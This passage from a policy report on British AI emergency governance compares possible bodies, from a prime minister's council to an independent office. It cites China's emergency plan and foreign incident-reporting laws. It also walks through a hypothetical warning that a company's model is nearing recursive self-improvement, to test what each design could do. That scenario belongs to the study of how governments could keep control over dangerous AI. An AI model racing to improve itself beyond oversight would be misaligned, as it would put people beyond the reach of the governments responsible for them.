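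Central action can also leave out the government's own services. The pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services such as health, energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would cover data centres too. Ministers promised an amendment after the attack on the work and pensions department. But according to 10 Downing Street, it commits them only to reviewing whether the rules should cover government services, so the department could face weaker duties than a water company.

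The Institute for Government, which has long warned about the cost of reorganising Whitehall, joined the debate in December 2026. The title of its *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* emphasises readiness, which is a better test than the number of new bodies. In its podcast episode *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, Alex Hern of The Economist discussed what the prime minister "or anyone else" could do to prepare for the next AI shock. Much of the work will fall to people other than the prime minister, such as the official who has to keep benefit payments going.

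### China's emergency plan

China has instead added AI to its existing disaster-response system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

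Chinese emergency law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Officials have used these stages for floods, accidents and epidemics since the 2000s. In September 2025, a national standards committee applied them to generative AI in guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, companies should monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when something goes wrong, and assess their response afterwards.

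Adding AI to the list of emergencies that officials already plan for is cheap and quick. It spares them from arguing over whether AI is part of their job, and it avoids creating another overlapping body. But listing AI does not by itself prepare a government for an incident. Zhang and colleagues judge that China is still underprepared for catastrophic AI incidents, because most of its rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security failures. They want the government to require companies to test for specific dangerous capabilities and decide in advance what they will do if a model has them.

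An AI emergency might also be hard to recognize at first. Local officials can see a flood, but a company's own engineers may be the only people who know that a model has begun improving itself. Many of China's leading AI companies are at least subject to Chinese law, an advantage Britain lacks.

Britain could copy part of this easily, since it already tests 23 emergency capabilities. The obstacle is its risk register, which, Mengesha and colleagues point out, lists AI as a chronic pressure on other problems instead of a possible sudden emergency. Ministers could change that without creating a new institution. This approach would not provide technical expertise or an independent check, so it works better as an addition to the other designs than as a replacement.

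### Permanence or the ability to change

The case for a permanent body is that governments lose what they learn. Hallett found that departments had lost much of what they learned from exercises because of staff turnover, and a body with a legal basis and long-serving staff should retain more. The Tony Blair Institute proposes using AI to help preserve institutional memory of decisions and lessons, according to The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026). Better records would help, but departments already had the lessons of Exercise Cygnus in a written report and failed to act on enough of them.

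Permanence can also preserve a mistake. The 2011 flu plan lasted nine years under three prime ministers, which probably made it look more reliable than it was. A body designed in 2027 around the fear that AI would rapidly improve itself could become equally out of date if AI progress slowed or the main danger turned out to be mass unemployment.

Parliament can set a body's duties in law but leave the details open. An Act could require an audit every year and protect the auditor from dismissal, while letting the auditor choose the scenarios. Special powers should be easier to remove. The Coronavirus Act 2020 let MPs vote every six months on whether its temporary powers should continue, and most of them expired after two years. A taskforce's unusual spending powers could be subject to the same terms, so that ministers would have to justify keeping them.

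### Growth and safety

Supporters of a single remit think a government that studies only the dangers will fall behind. Tony Blair told The National that countries suffer "profound and compounding disadvantage" if they fail to absorb major technologies. Ed de Minckwitz, who proposed the Superintelligence Council, makes a similar argument about the state. In *Can AI do it better?*, he notes that the civil service grew from 384,000 people in June 2016 to 514,000 in December 2024, a rise of about a third, and says ministers usually respond to a problem by hiring. He expects the countries that adopt AI fastest to gain the most.

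A single remit covering both the benefits and the risks of AI is also practical. Officials who use AI every day learn how it fails, and someone has to weigh the benefits against the risks anyway. Burnham's committee can weigh them because it covers both.

Mad cow disease in Britain shows the danger of making one body responsible for both supporting an industry and keeping its products safe. In the 1980s and 1990s the agriculture ministry supported farmers and also oversaw much of food safety. It reassured people that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government admitted that the disease had probably spread to humans, and the human form eventually killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry later found that the ministry had not set out to favour farmers over consumers. Officials had thought the risk was remote and were anxious to avoid a panic. But the public stopped believing them, and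 in 2000 the government gave food safety to a separate agency.

AI ministers face a similar problem of trust. A YouGov poll that The National cited in September 2026 found that one in three Britons considered AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, up from 15% a year earlier. In December Narayan sensibly advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks. But if he later says a new AI system is safe, people may reasonably wonder whether he is saying so because his job includes promoting AI.

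The mad cow case suggests keeping the people who assess the danger separate from those who promote the product, even if ministers weigh both at the end. Burnham's arrangement works well for weighing the two together, but it separates them badly because AISI is now in the same office as a taskforce whose job is to spread the use of AI.

### A warning about recursive self-improvement

Suppose that in early 2027 AISI tells ministers that a company in California may be weeks away from recursive self-improvement. The company's unreleased model runs mostly in American data centres and partly in one in Wales. This case is hypothetical, but AISI did raise the same danger, without giving a date, in a letter of November 2026.

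Ministers would have to act on a warning that might be wrong, because the evidence would probably be incomplete. According to Inc. Russia's account of that letter, the average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. That is roughly a twelvefold rise, but companies supplied much of the data. AISI's directors also thought that shortages of computing power and training data, and AI's difficulty with ambiguous results, could slow progress.

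British law would give them few powers over the company:

- The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block takeovers and some sales of technology, but it does not stop a company from improving its own model.
- The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 might let them close the data centre in Wales. The emergency would have to be happening or about to happen, and threaten serious damage in Britain, so the company's lawyers could argue that a forecast was not enough.
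- The cyber bill, as ministers introduced it, would let them give some companies orders for national security reasons, but it is not yet law and deals with the security of computer systems.

A committee under the prime minister would at least get the warning to the top of government quickly, as happened with AISI's letter in November. By Tuesday the committee could tell every department to test its backups, ask the foreign secretary to call Washington, and have lawyers draft emergency regulations for the Welsh site. The Attorney General would advise on the law, but nobody outside the government would check whether AISI had read the evidence correctly.

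The committee would most likely get stuck on that question. The company might deny everything, and the business secretary might object to closing a Welsh employer even though the model would keep running in America. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over whether a danger threshold has been crossed can block action. AI companies also publish different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has reached one.

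An AI minister might be the first to hear, because AISI is part of Narayan's job. He could phone the company's executives, whom he probably knows, and ask them to pause. But he could not order the work and pensions department to do anything, and he could not make emergency regulations himself. When there is no time for the King to make them on ministers' advice, the 2004 Act allows only the prime minister, secretaries of state and the Treasury's senior ministers to do so. MPs could question Narayan afterwards. His part of the response would stall as soon as he needed help from a more senior colleague who was busy or unconvinced.

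Patrick Vallance's AI Taskforce would also hear the warning quickly, since it shares an office with AISI. If it had its own money, it could hire engineers that week and rent servers to run essential services on openly available models, with auditors checking the spending later. But some defences take months to build, however much the taskforce spends, and it has no power to make the company stop. It might also not welcome the warning, because it wants to attract investment.

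An independent office might not hear, because AISI would have no duty to tell it unless Parliament had created one. Nor could the office order any action. Its most useful work would come before that Monday, because its last audit would show ministers which departments had working backups. During the week it could give a second opinion on AISI's evidence, perhaps within two days, which would help with the argument holding up the committee. Deciding when to publish would then be hard, because an early announcement might cause panic or encourage a rival company to hurry, while a late one would leave MPs uninformed.

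### The designs compared

The table applies the four questions from the start of the report. "Evidence" means experience of AI bodies or settled facts about British government, "analogy" means experience from another field, and "argument" means untested reasoning.

| Design | Who gets the information? | Who can decide? | Who checks? | What survives a change of government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council under the prime minister | AISI and company leaders reach the chair directly (evidence) | It binds ministers, but not companies (evidence) | No outsider, and members may hesitate to disagree (analogy) | Probably the officials, perhaps not the meetings (analogy) |
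| Single AI minister | Good access to AISI, less to other departments (evidence) | More senior ministers (evidence) | MPs, by asking questions (evidence) | Perhaps the post, but rarely the person (evidence) |
| AI minister in every department | Close to each department's systems (argument) | Each secretary of state (evidence) | Other departments' ministers, by comparison (argument) | Little, because ministers move often (analogy) |
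| Taskforce | Specialists, if it can hire them (evidence) | Its chair, within a budget (analogy) | Auditors, afterwards (analogy) | Expertise may last (evidence), special powers probably not (argument) |
| Independent office | Departments, if an Act requires it (analogy), and perhaps companies (argument) | Nobody, because it only advises (analogy) | It checks the others (analogy) | Its legal duties, but perhaps not its budget (analogy) |
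| No new body | Regulators know their own sectors (evidence) | Existing ministers and regulators (evidence) | The National Audit Office (evidence) | Most of it (evidence) |

The table lists more analogies for the independent office than for any other design, so its supporters should be modest about how well it would work. However, it is the only new design in the table whose main purpose is to check whether the other bodies are doing their jobs. The council has better evidence, mostly because it already exists and uses ordinary constitutional powers.

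These two are the most promising pair, for much the same reasons that Hallett recommended a committee and a statutory body. A taskforce makes sense for a few large purchases once the auditors have found what is missing. An AI minister can run the work between committee meetings, but the invented case shows how little that minister could do alone.

Mengesha and colleagues rated mobilising institutions, which committees are good at, as helpful in many of their scenarios. But they judged that it would decide the outcome without serious harm to others in only 4% of scenarios. Containing the use of a dangerous model met that standard in 32%, the highest share of any action. The results are tentative, but a committee that meets promptly and has no power to contain a dangerous model could be useful in most crises and still fail in the worst ones.

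### What no British body can order

Better organisation within the British government would not let it stop the model in California. Parliament could ban the company from selling to British customers, but Britain makes up only about 3% of the world economy, and a company that expected to build superintelligence might accept the loss.

A British body also could not make Anthropic open its files in America. At Burnham's hearing, the Labour MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's study, according to the transcript that Byrne published. Anthropic had given the evaluator access, which the law did not require, but it still controlled what the public could read. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies, but a company would have to agree to that or its own government would have to require it.

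Other places have begun to require incident reports. Zhang and colleagues describe a Californian law that requires large developers to tell the state within 24 hours about incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and the EU's code of practice allows two days for the most serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Britain could ask those governments to pass on what they learn. But a model's improvement at AI research might not count as an incident under any of these rules, because it hasn't caused any injury or damage.

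A company can also slow down by choice. On the day Burnham spoke to MPs, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. No government could have acted that quickly, but the delay applied only to Anthropic, and a competitor could have used the six weeks to catch up. Amodei himself set out principles for legislation that month, including independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

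Governments could close some of these gaps together, but the present timetable is too slow. The G20 leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, months after the company in the example would have succeeded or failed. The Straits Times reported that Burnham has acknowledged the world can't wait that long. AISI planned to publish draft standards much sooner, but they would be voluntary, so companies could ignore them.

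The US government has the most direct legal power over an American company, so Britain's most urgent task abroad is to agree in advance with Washington on whom to call, what evidence to share, and how quickly each side will answer. Donald Trump may not want such an agreement. If he refused to act on AISI's warning, Burnham could publish the evidence, ask other governments for help, and use the remaining weeks to protect British services.
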